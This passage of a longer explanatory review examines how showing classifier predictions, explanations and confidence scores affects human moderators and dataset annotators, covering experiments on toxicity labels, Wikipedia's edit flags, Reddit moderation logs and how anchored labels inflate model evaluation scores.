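Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on posts where the explanation was wrong. This is encouraging, but the study was a mild test of whether wrong explanations mislead moderators. A tenth of the posts broke the rules but had an explanation that gave the wrong reason, so a moderator who believed it would still have reached the right verdict. Only another tenth were acceptable posts that the explanation made look like violations. Moderators were also told to judge the post, not the explanation, and most of the posts were openly hateful, unlike the subtle ones in Zhang and colleagues'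 experiment.

People wrote and edited these explanations because the best available model would have made too many errors. Even so, some moderators complained about inaccuracies, and some said they still had to read the whole post for context. Calabrese and colleagues measured how much time good explanations could save. A typical classifier's explanations would have saved less at the time.

### What newer language models add

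Better models write better explanations, but their wrong explanations may be harder to spot. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations of hate speech by Claude and by models based on Llama. When the system had misclassified a text, they rated the content of its explanation lower, although the writing was still fluent. Some also complained that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The annotators were asked only to rate the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether reading them would have changed anyone's labels.

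Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results on whether such explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an explanation followed a language model's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong, they answered 17.2% of questions correctly, a lower share than people who saw no explanation did.

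*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on questions from a law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best of four groups on both measures. They got 72.5% of the questions right, against 48.5% for people who saw only predictions and 60% for the model alone. The task may explain some of this success, because an admission test question contains what a reader needs to check the argument for each answer, and so can help the reader spot a bad explanation. Explanations of toxicity labels are harder to check this way because a comment does not contain its readers' reactions.

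The most promising recent result on toxicity comes from explanations that point out what an existing judgement missed, rather than defend a prediction. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to produce such explanations. Their 232 participants predicted whether most annotators had called a conversation between a person and a chatbot toxic. Participants always saw the label given by one demographic group, university-educated millennial Asian women. During training, the model earned a reward only for naming features of the text that would improve a prediction already based on that group's label.

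Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven with each of four kinds of help.

| Help beyond the group's label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| A second model's direct prediction | 48.2% |
| Features related to toxicity in general | 48.0% |
| Features the group's label had missed | 60.9% |

The 11-point gain is well outside the margin of error, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance. A leaked label is unlikely to explain the gain, because people who were openly shown a prediction did no better than people with no extra help. People may still have trusted a description of the conversation more than a prediction alone. The conversations were with chatbots, and nobody has tested this kind of help on comments like those from Wikipedia, where the starting point would be the moderator's own judgement instead of another group's label.

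## Changing when and how the prediction is shown

Websites and dataset builders can change when and how a prediction is shown more easily than they can change how people weigh advice. They can hide the prediction until people have answered, show a figure for its reliability, or ask people to decide beforehand which predictions the software may act on. Any of these changes could make people agree with the classifier less often, which is easy to mistake for better judgement.

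Suppose a new screen halves the switch rate in the toxicity experiment, from 18% to 9%, but people still switch blindly. Accuracy then rises from 51.3% to 52.9% by the formula for blind switching, because people follow a poor model less often. If the model were right 80% of the time, the same screen would lower accuracy from 59.0% to 56.7%. People are no better at spotting the model's errors in either case. A change improves selectivity only if it reduces the influence of wrong predictions more than that of right ones, so experiments need to report the two effects separately.

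### Answering before seeing the prediction

Suppose a participant reads the comment that ends "Just wondering", answers "a minority", and only then sees that the model predicts "a majority". She can keep her answer or change it. Researchers who study advice call this arrangement a judge-advisor system and usually credit it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). Yaniv's students, who guessed the dates of historical events, also answered before seeing advice.

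Having an annotator answer before she sees the prediction should mainly weaken anchoring, because she reads the comment with no prediction to start from. It does less to counter the other ways the prediction can influence her. If she thinks the model knows how readers react, she has just as much reason to follow it after answering. If she is in a hurry, she can click any answer and then accept the model's. She may also anchor on her own first answer. Carton and colleagues suggested this order but did not test it. They expected it to save less time, since people would have to decide carefully before getting any help.

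Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists each check the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Some radiologists saw this output from the start, while others saw it only after entering provisional diagnoses.

Answering before seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its prediction from the start could have gained a lot by following it. They did only marginally better, because they also followed its mistakes.

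Answering first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers. But radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may have made them more inclined to defend it. The study was small, and experts may behave differently from crowdworkers. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with lay people on other tasks. One found marginally better predictions when people answered first, and the other found no difference.

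This order also leaves a record of what each person thought without help. A dataset builder who wants people's own reactions can keep the first answers and discard the revisions. The model can still influence those first answers, because people who see its prediction after every comment may gradually learn to label as it does.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used this order in a project for the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators working in 11 languages judged what short texts implied about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. To avoid anchoring the annotators, the researchers showed them a language model's answers only after their initial judgements. The researchers did not measure whether the delay made a difference.

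The project does show that a prediction can be useful even after people have labeled the text. The model flagged cases that people had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. For most of the nine attributes, the original annotators had missed a large share of the texts that deserved the label, often about half. That figure makes them look more careless than they were, because the researchers chose to recheck texts where the model and the annotators disagreed, and had also revised the guidelines.

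Rechecking disagreements can bring back the influence that the order was meant to remove. When labels are either yes or no, changing one that differs from the model's always makes it match. If reviewers recheck only disagreements, agreement with the model will therefore rise even if they judge every text fairly, and mistakes that annotators share with the model will remain. Gao and colleagues limited this problem by also rechecking some texts on which the model and the annotators agreed. A senior expert audited randomly chosen labels and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

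Dataset builders can also hide the model's labels altogether. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, tried this with two annotators. The annotators first checked and corrected a language model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 Polish texts. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they then labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the labels for the remaining 160 texts.

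The small drop in agreement is only weak evidence that the model had little influence, because there were just two annotators, they had already seen how the model labelled 40 texts, and emotion labels have no correct answers to check against. The extra time is easier to interpret. These annotators went from correcting pre-filled labels to supplying every label themselves, whereas Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists had to enter their own diagnoses whether or not they saw the prediction first. Hiding a prediction probably adds the most time when annotators would otherwise only have to correct labels that were already filled in.

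### Forcing people to think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements to make people think. They are meant for people who accept suggestions to save effort. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to work through a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

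The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. On one screen, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. On another they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and on a third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two simpler screens showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another offered no AI help. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove.

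| Measure | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

These averages also imply how often people were correct when the AI was right. On each screen, people judged nine meals with a right suggestion and three with a wrong one. People who saw the suggestion at once were correct on 56% of all meals but only 8% of those with a wrong suggestion, so they must have been correct on about 72% of those with a right one. The same calculation gives about 67% for people who were forced to think.

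Forcing therefore reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 points and with right ones by only about five. People seem to have become more selective, not just less likely to agree, although the five-point figure could easily be off by several points. Overall accuracy barely changed because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. On these figures, forcing would raise accuracy if the AI were wrong on more than about a fifth of the meals.

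Even with forcing, people with the AI did much worse than people without it on the meals it got wrong. The AI's mistakes were unusually easy to catch, because it had overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the photograph and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognized. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the error, but a toxicity prediction can't be checked this way.

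The three forcing screens did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't tell from the experiment how much answering first contributes by itself. The 30-second wait would be impractical for toxicity labels, since participants in Carton and colleagues' experiment took only about 12 seconds per comment.

People rated the forcing screens as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not more difficult. People who trusted and liked a screen less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. The forcing screens improved decisions only when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy stayed the same. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, nevertheless describes the trade-off as better decisions in exchange for worse usability.

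Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their evidence is strongest for the whole decision, which was what ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on that decision rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The two groups gained similar amounts, 21 and 17 points, on picking the ingredient to remove, which is closer to choosing a toxicity label.

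Buçinca and colleagues suggest limiting the annoyance by using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For example, a moderation site could hide the prediction until people have answered if the classifier's score is near the threshold, and show it right away for all other comments.

### Showing confidence or an error rate

Someone who sensibly treats a prediction as evidence but misjudges how reliable it is needs to know how often the model is wrong. Hiding the prediction doesn't help her. An error rate tells her this for the model as a whole, and a confidence display gives a figure for each prediction.

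In the earlier example, a participant is torn between "a minority" and "a majority", and the model predicts "a majority". If she knows only that the model is right 37.5% of the time, she should follow it unless she is more than 64% sure of "a minority". If the screen also showed a reliable probability that each prediction is right, then by the same calculation that threshold would rise to 92% when the probability is 80% and fall to 56% when it is 30%.

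Knowing the model's error rate can correct how much an annotator trusts it in general, but she can only get better at choosing which predictions to follow by using her own sense of which comments she finds hard. A confidence display can improve that choice directly, because it shows her which predictions to doubt.

Both kinds of figure have to be accurate for the comments she is labelling. For example, Carton and colleagues' model was 86% accurate on ordinary comments, but that figure would have badly misled people about its accuracy on the comments in the experiment.

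Confidence scores can be misleading in the same way. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Wikipedia comments and ran it on Reddit comments. Of the comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, only 58% were toxic. A moderator who believed the scores would have trusted these predictions far too much. Fogliato and colleagues warned their radiologists that the AI's confidence scores might not be true probabilities, but all of the radiologists saw the scores, so the study doesn't show what effect the scores had.

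One of Buçinca and colleagues' simple screens included a message stating the AI's confidence in its suggestion, but only when its confidence was low. People who saw this message did not do significantly better on any measure than people who saw the same suggestion and explanation without it. However, fewer than 50 people on average used each screen, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

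In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people were more accurate when they saw the AI's calibrated probabilities than when they had no AI help, though they still overruled the AI too often where it was most reliable. No group saw the AI's verdict without a probability, so the gain may come from the prediction itself rather than the confidence attached to it.

The wording of an error rate also matters, since Lai and Tan's participants seemed to misunderstand a percentage but not a count out of ten. A site that displays an error rate would probably do better with "wrong on 6 of the last 10 comments like this" than with a percentage, provided it has checked enough comments to know the rate.

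### Deciding in advance where the model may act

In conditional delegation, people decide which kinds of comment they trust the model to judge before it acts on any of them. Lai and colleagues tested a version with simple rules such as this one:

*If a comment contains the word "you" and the model predicts that it is toxic, report it.*

To write the rule, a moderator searches past comments for "you" and looks at the model's predictions for them. If the "toxic" predictions seem mostly right, she adds the word to her list. The software then reports new comments that contain "you" and the model predicts are toxic. It takes no action on comments that match no rule, but moderators can review them by hand if they have time.

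Many Reddit moderators already write rules for AutoModerator, a tool that can act on the words alone. An AutoModerator rule for "you" would report "thank you" along with the insults. Lai and colleagues' model was good at detecting whether "you" was part of an attack, so the combined rule worked well on Wikipedia comments.

Delegation avoids the usual problem with visible predictions because nobody has to label a comment with the model's prediction beside it. The moderator judges the model on a whole group of comments, where she can notice, for example, that it often mislabels friendly swearing. But she still sees its predictions while writing the rules, and they could sway her into writing a bad rule, which would repeat the mistake on every comment it covers. The experiment did not measure how often this happened.

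Lai and colleagues recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk. Half wrote rules for Wikipedia comments like those in the model's training data, and half for Reddit comments, which the model had not been trained on. A quarter of each half wrote plain word rules without any model. The rest saw the model's predictions. Some also saw highlighted words, and some of those also saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. Everyone had to write at least ten rules. They earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

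The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. On Wikipedia comments, the model alone was more precise than plain word rules, and restricting the model with people's rules made it more precise still. On Reddit comments, people's rules again made the model more precise, but the combination was no more precise than plain word rules.

On the Reddit comments, people who saw a list of the words the model relied on most did significantly worse than people who wrote plain word rules. They seem to have copied words from the list without checking them carefully. One was "fuck", which on Wikipedia's talk pages usually signals an attack but which Reddit users often write harmlessly. The list also helped people write rules faster, with less effort, when they most needed to check the model.

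Precision can also rise while the software misses more toxic comments. Suppose a model flags 100 comments, 70 of them toxic, and a moderator's rules cover 50 of the 100, including 40 toxic ones. If the software reports only those 50, precision rises from 70% to 80%, but the other 30 toxic comments go unreported. Lai and colleagues accepted this trade-off because moderators have little time and already leave most comments unreviewed. When the team ran a version of its model on a real Reddit forum, the moderators wanted it switched off because it reported too many harmless comments.

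Delegation resembles letting an AI decide only the cases it is confident about, except that people specify in words which cases it decides instead of relying on the model's confidence. This helps with unfamiliar comments, where even a very high score may be unreliable.

Real moderators might write better rules than the participants did. As Lai and colleagues point out, the participants had only about ten minutes and did not know the communities, whereas moderators know how their members talk and can test a rule against past decisions. Moderators would also have to update their rules as the community's language changes, and a ten-minute experiment can't measure that work.

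### Benefits, costs and evidence

Only the delegation experiment used toxic comments, and its participants wrote rules instead of labelling individual comments. The evidence for the other changes comes from different tasks.

| Change | Benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Less influence from wrong predictions, and a record of unassisted answers | Less influence from right predictions too | Weak to moderate: 19 radiologists |
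| Hide the prediction | No direct influence on the label | About 50% more time than correcting the model's labels | Very weak: two annotators |
| Force people to think | Large drop in agreement with wrong suggestions, apparently a smaller one with right suggestions | More complex screen, and sometimes a wait | Moderate: 199 people judging meals |
| Show confidence | Could show people which predictions to doubt | Misleading on unfamiliar comments | Weak: no clear benefit in a small test |
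| Show an error rate | Could correct people's overall trust in the model | Requires checking the model on the site's own comments | Weak: wording changed how people responded |
| Delegate by rule | More precise reports | Upkeep, and missed comments outside the rules | Moderate on familiar comments, weaker on unfamiliar ones |

Labeling takes longer when people don't see a prediction. The extra time is easiest to justify when they are reporting their own reactions, and hardest to justify when they are guessing what most readers will say and the classifier is accurate.

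## Visible flags in real moderation work

Unlike the crowdworkers in Carton and colleagues' experiment, moderators on a real site choose which comments to look at, can read the surrounding conversation and may have to defend their decisions to other members. The best evidence that visible predictions also change what working moderators do comes from *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021), a study of 23 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2019 to March 2020.

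### Wikipedia's coloured flags

Ordinary editors do most of the moderating on Wikipedia by undoing each other's changes. A classifier called ORES scores every edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. This category is wider than toxicity, since a damaging edit can be an insult, spam, vandalism or a newcomer's honest mistake.

An optional tool puts a coloured mark beside recent edits that score above set thresholds: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". Editors who turn the tool on see the orange and red marks by default but have to switch on the yellow ones.

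Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so to isolate the effect of the flags, TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. An edit just above the threshold is hardly worse than one just below it, and its writer has almost no control over which side it falls on. Reversals become gradually more common as scores rise. The researchers adjusted for this trend so they could attribute any sudden jump at the threshold to the flag. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works much like a randomized experiment, but only for edits near the thresholds.

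The researchers counted an edit as reversed if someone other than its writer undid it within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | Reversed, just below threshold | Reversed, just above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | about 5.6% | about 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | about 25% | about 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | about 73% | about 80% |

The flags clearly affected what happened to edits, especially at the two lower thresholds. The result for the top threshold is less reliable because some editions run bots that automatically reverse edits scoring above it, so part of that jump may involve no human decision.

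### Attention or judgement

A flag can affect both whether editors look at an edit and whether they then decide to reverse it. If editors look at 50% of the edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold and 94% of those just above it, and reverse half of the edits they look at, the reversal rate rises from 25% to 47% without anyone judging an edit differently. But if they look at every edit both below and above the threshold, the same rise means that the flag changed the decision on 22 of every 100 edits.

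The Wikipedia data can't distinguish between these two explanations. In the toxicity experiment, participants had to answer for every comment, so the ten-point rise in agreement came from how they answered, not which comments they chose to read. The larger jumps on Wikipedia therefore don't show that its editors defer to a classifier more than crowdworkers do.

The small jump at the top threshold fits the attention explanation. People had already looked at nearly all of the 73% of edits that were reversed without a red flag, so the flag could not draw attention to many more. But those edits may also have been so obviously bad that a flag would have done little to change anyone's judgement.

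A workplace study of video advertisements gets closer to separating the two, though it did not involve toxicity. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) had staff at their company check AI-generated advertisements for mistakes, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. AI models had already listed possible mistakes in each scene. Reviewers had to play nearly all of an advertisement before submitting a review, so they could not skip the scenes without flags.

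Seeing the AI's flags still made a large difference. On the same 60 advertisements, most reviewers could see the flags, and they marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who could not see them marked 26% on average. One person reviewed the advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes when the flags were visible and 19% when they were not.

Attention could still explain much of this gap, because a reviewer can watch a whole scene and miss a pocket until someone points it out. The person who reviewed both ways also seemed to tire without the findings, marking 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20. With the findings, that share stayed between 50% and 61%. Lack of time was probably not the main cause, since far fewer scenes were marked even in the slower reviews without findings than in reviews with them.

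There are also signs that the reviewers deferred too much to the AI. They accepted 75% of its product flags, but only 46% of such flags were correct on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The advertisements in the main test probably contained more mistakes than those scenes, which would make more of the flags correct. Agarwaal and colleagues had no independent labels for the advertisements, so they could not tell how many of the extra marks were right. But the reviewers did reject 153 of the AI's 187 flags for mispronounced words, which they could check by listening.

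### Whether the extra reversals were right

The extra reversals were an improvement if the flags helped Wikipedia's editors find damage they would otherwise have missed, but did harm if the flags persuaded them to undo acceptable edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had no correct answer for each edit, so they looked at how often a third person undid the reversal, which suggests that person thought it was a mistake.

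When editors reversed edits by unregistered users, who edit without logging in, the share of those reversals that someone later undid fell from 3.08% just below the "likely damaging" threshold to 2.81% just above it. Based on the reversal rates for this group, editors would reverse roughly 335 of 1,000 such edits without a flag, and someone would undo about ten of those reversals. With a flag, editors would reverse about 502, and someone would undo about 14. Someone would undo only about four of the 167 extra reversals, which is no worse than the usual rate.

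This is weak evidence that the extra reversals were correct. Most mistaken reversals may stand because nobody notices them. Someone who does notice may see the same flag on the original edit and defer to it, so the flag could reduce objections without improving decisions. The fall is also tiny, and the researchers' range for the change on English Wikipedia runs from a drop of 0.55 percentage points to a rise of 0.27. They detected no change among registered editors who had not created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile.

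### Who gained and who lost

Flags affected some groups of editors more than others. Wikipedia's moderators tend to be suspicious of unregistered editors, and the list of recent edits shows who is logged in. It also shows whether a registered editor has a user page, which most committed editors create early.

| Flag | Group | Reversed, below threshold | Reversed, above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
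| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap between unregistered and registered editors shrank from 18 points to about 6. At "maybe damaging", it shrank from about 9 points to 5. Moderators had apparently been leaving in place edits by registered editors that they would have reversed if an unregistered editor had made them. They may not have looked at those edits, or may have looked and given editors they recognized the benefit of the doubt.

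The comparison by user page had the opposite result. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the gap between editors without a user page and editors with one grew from under 2 points to almost 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators may never have been especially suspicious of people without user pages, so there was little unfairness for a flag to correct. The classifier is also somewhat biased against these editors, and flags would pass that bias on. But it is even more biased against unregistered editors, so its bias alone can't explain why the two comparisons differ.

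Edits by both registered and unregistered editors were reversed more often when they crossed a threshold, and the gap between the two groups narrowed because the increase was larger for registered editors. Many edits near the lowest threshold come from well-meaning newcomers, whom reversals can drive away.

### People who moderate comments

Nobody has run a comparable study of flags on comments. Apart from Calabrese and colleagues' experiment with explanations at Snapchat, most of the evidence on working comment moderators comes from surveys and logs, which have no baseline of moderators working without assistance.

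Moderators' accounts show how automatic flags guide their attention. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators. Reddit's review queue combines posts and comments reported by users with those caught by software, including AutoModerator's word rules. All but four moderators used the queue, most commonly to review what the software had removed. Some started with these removals so they could quickly restore legitimate posts, while others started with user reports.

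Moderators who open the queue to look for wrongful removals expect to find some, so a flag can make them suspicious of the software instead of the comment. Most of the moderators also said they regularly left the queue to read the surrounding conversation or check a user's history, which few of the experiments on toxicity labels allowed.

Reddit moderators often overrule bots. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit's logs to analyse 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 forums over five years. About one in seven decisions belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, nearly always restoring something the bot had removed. The paper also reports that bots were involved in only 46% of disputed cases, which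 is hard to reconcile with the 87%, so the exact share of cases in which a person overruled a bot is uncertain.

Many of these mistakes were easy to see. In one forum, a filter meant to catch discussion of transgender topics removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". Alipour and colleagues also found that language models predicted the final decision more accurately when a person had overruled a bot than when nobody had disputed the bot's decision. Moderators may therefore mostly correct the software when its mistake is obvious from the text, and leave its harder decisions alone.

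The logs can't be used to measure how often moderators wrongly accepted a removal, though, because a moderator who didn't dispute a bot's decision may have agreed with it, deferred to it or never seen it. In some forums, filters removed comments for words such as "idiot" even when the writers were describing themselves, and people rarely restored those comments. Many of the forums were political or controversial, and they had volunteered to publish their logs. The data stop in November 2022, and the examples come from word filters, whose mistakes are cruder than those of a modern classifier.

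*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026), a much smaller study, examined how paid moderators handled ten uncivil comments from the news site AOL. Software had either published each comment and sent it for checking or held it until a person approved it. The moderators' final decisions matched the software's on six of the ten. They differed on both comments in the hate speech category, blocking one that the software had published and publishing one that it had held. Ten hand-picked comments can't show how often moderators overrule the software, and we don't know what these moderators would have decided without it.

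However good their judgement is, moderators can't correct a model's mistakes in decisions they never see, and companies are sending them fewer decisions to review. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* that using a model's labels at TikTok reduced the human work of labelling videos by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of content.

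### Workers who overruled wrong scores

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled a model more often when it was wrong. These workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on its records about the family. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated.

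A software fault produced some wrong scores, partly because the program read certain records as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with recalculated ones. Of all cases labelled "mandatory", staff sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those labelled by mistake. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

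Staff took the tool into account, investigating 71% of the highest-risk cases after it arrived, up from 58% before. However, they were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated these cases about as often as correctly scored ones, except among cases with the highest displayed scores.

The staff had information that the model lacked. They had heard the call, which the model never used, and they could look up the correct values in the county's records where the program had read zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would have caught as many mistakes.

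Some of this pattern would have appeared even if staff had ignored the scores, because experienced workers would worry about many of the same families that a model using correct records would rate as high risk. Nobody decided the same calls without a score, so the study can't measure how selectively staff relied on the scores. The recalculated score is also a prediction that could be wrong about a child's safety, though later decisions give it some support. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

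## What happens when the resulting labels are used as ground truth

Ground truth is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a model. People sometimes see a model's prediction while making these labels. For *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked a model's labels for 200 conversations in which people had asked a chatbot for legal help. They marked the topic label as correct in 94% of their judgements, and the checked labels became the test set for the final evaluation. The paper acknowledges that the reviewers may have been anchored to the model's labels because they didn't label the conversations from scratch.

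Suppose a classifier predicts that a comment is toxic, and a reviewer who would have called it harmless accepts the prediction. The dataset builder combines her label with four other people's and stores the result, often without recording that she saw the prediction. If the combined label is "toxic" and the comment goes into a test set, the classifier's prediction is counted as correct, even though it influenced the label. If the comment goes into a training set instead, the next classifier learns to label similar comments toxic, and its predictions may later be shown to other reviewers.

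Even a modest shift in people's labels can noticeably change a model's score. Measured against the participants' answers, Carton and colleagues' model would have been ten points more accurate when participants could see its predictions than when they couldn't.

### Why more reviewers don't remove the shift

Dataset builders often ask several people to label each comment and keep the majority's answer, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of five people is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time, and a larger group is right more often. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes people are right more often than not and make mistakes independently.

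A visible prediction pushes everyone in the same direction, so their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose 40% of all readers would call a comment toxic, which makes "not toxic" the correct majority label. If *p* is the chance that one reader calls it toxic, the chance that at least three of five do is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With *p* at 0.40, this comes to 32%, so the majority of five readers already gets such a divisive comment wrong about a third of the time. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts "toxic" and, as in the toxicity experiment, 18% of the people who would have disagreed switch to match it. The chance that one reader calls the comment toxic rises to 0.40 + 0.18 × 0.60 = 0.508, and the chance of a toxic majority label rises to 51.5%.

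| Readers per comment | Majority says "toxic", no prediction | Majority says "toxic", wrong prediction visible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 51.5% |
| 101 | 2% | 56% |

Adding readers nearly eliminates the error when no prediction is shown, but makes it slightly more likely when the wrong prediction is visible. Each reader would have been right 60% of the time, so a switch rate above one in six lowers that to below half, and a larger group is then more likely to be wrong. The threshold is higher for less divisive comments. If only 10% of readers would call a comment toxic, the switch rate would have to exceed 44%.

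Storing the share of readers who call a comment toxic, instead of the majority's answer, doesn't solve the problem either. The recorded share for the first comment would be about 0.51 instead of 0.40, however many people rated it.

*Max-MIG* (2019) describes a similar situation, in which junior experts make highly correlated mistakes because the same senior expert advised them all. It proposes a way of combining labels that still works when some of the experts' mistakes are correlated like this. In pre-annotation, however, all the reviewers usually see the same model's suggestion, so there may be no independent opinions to compare theirs with.

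### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

The best evidence on how much this inflates a model's score comes from a task other than toxicity labeling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, producing more than 7,000 annotations. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Workers could apply any of 20 labels to each excerpt, such as "family and friends" when these influenced someone's health decisions.

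Five people labelled each excerpt without help, as a baseline. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted among the answer options. Another group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model. Each person worked in only one condition.

The researchers measured overlap as the share of the model's suggested labels that people also chose.

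| Share of GPT-4's labels chosen by | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Majority voting exaggerates how much individuals changed. If every suggested label had the same chance of being chosen, raising that chance from 45% to 70% would raise the majority figure from 41% to 84%. That rise still implies a switch rate of about 45%, far above the 18% in the toxicity experiment. People may be more willing to accept help when choosing among 20 labels than when judging a single comment.

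Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models as a dataset builder would, using a measure called the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, suppose a model applies a label to 20 excerpts, 10 of them correctly, and misses another 15 that should have received it. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 40%, which gives an F1 score of 0.44 out of a possible 1.

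GPT-4's average score across the 20 labels was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the majority of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Both models had produced their labels before anyone reviewed them, so the whole increase came from changes in people's answers.

The increase varied a lot between labels. GPT-4's score for trust in community organizations went from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score for discussing life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81, perhaps because people had already agreed with the model on that label. The shift could also change what a researcher concludes about the conversations. The unassisted majority found only four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19.

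These results don't show that the extra labels were wrong. People choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. GPT-4 may also have applied some labels more broadly than people did. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to help distinguish these possibilities. But 0.79 is a misleading estimate of how well GPT-4 predicts the labels people would choose without seeing its suggestions.

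The suggestions didn't save time. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They didn't do significantly better on the test questions hidden in the task, but those questions were easy, so a real improvement in understanding could have gone undetected.

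### Testing one model on another's labels

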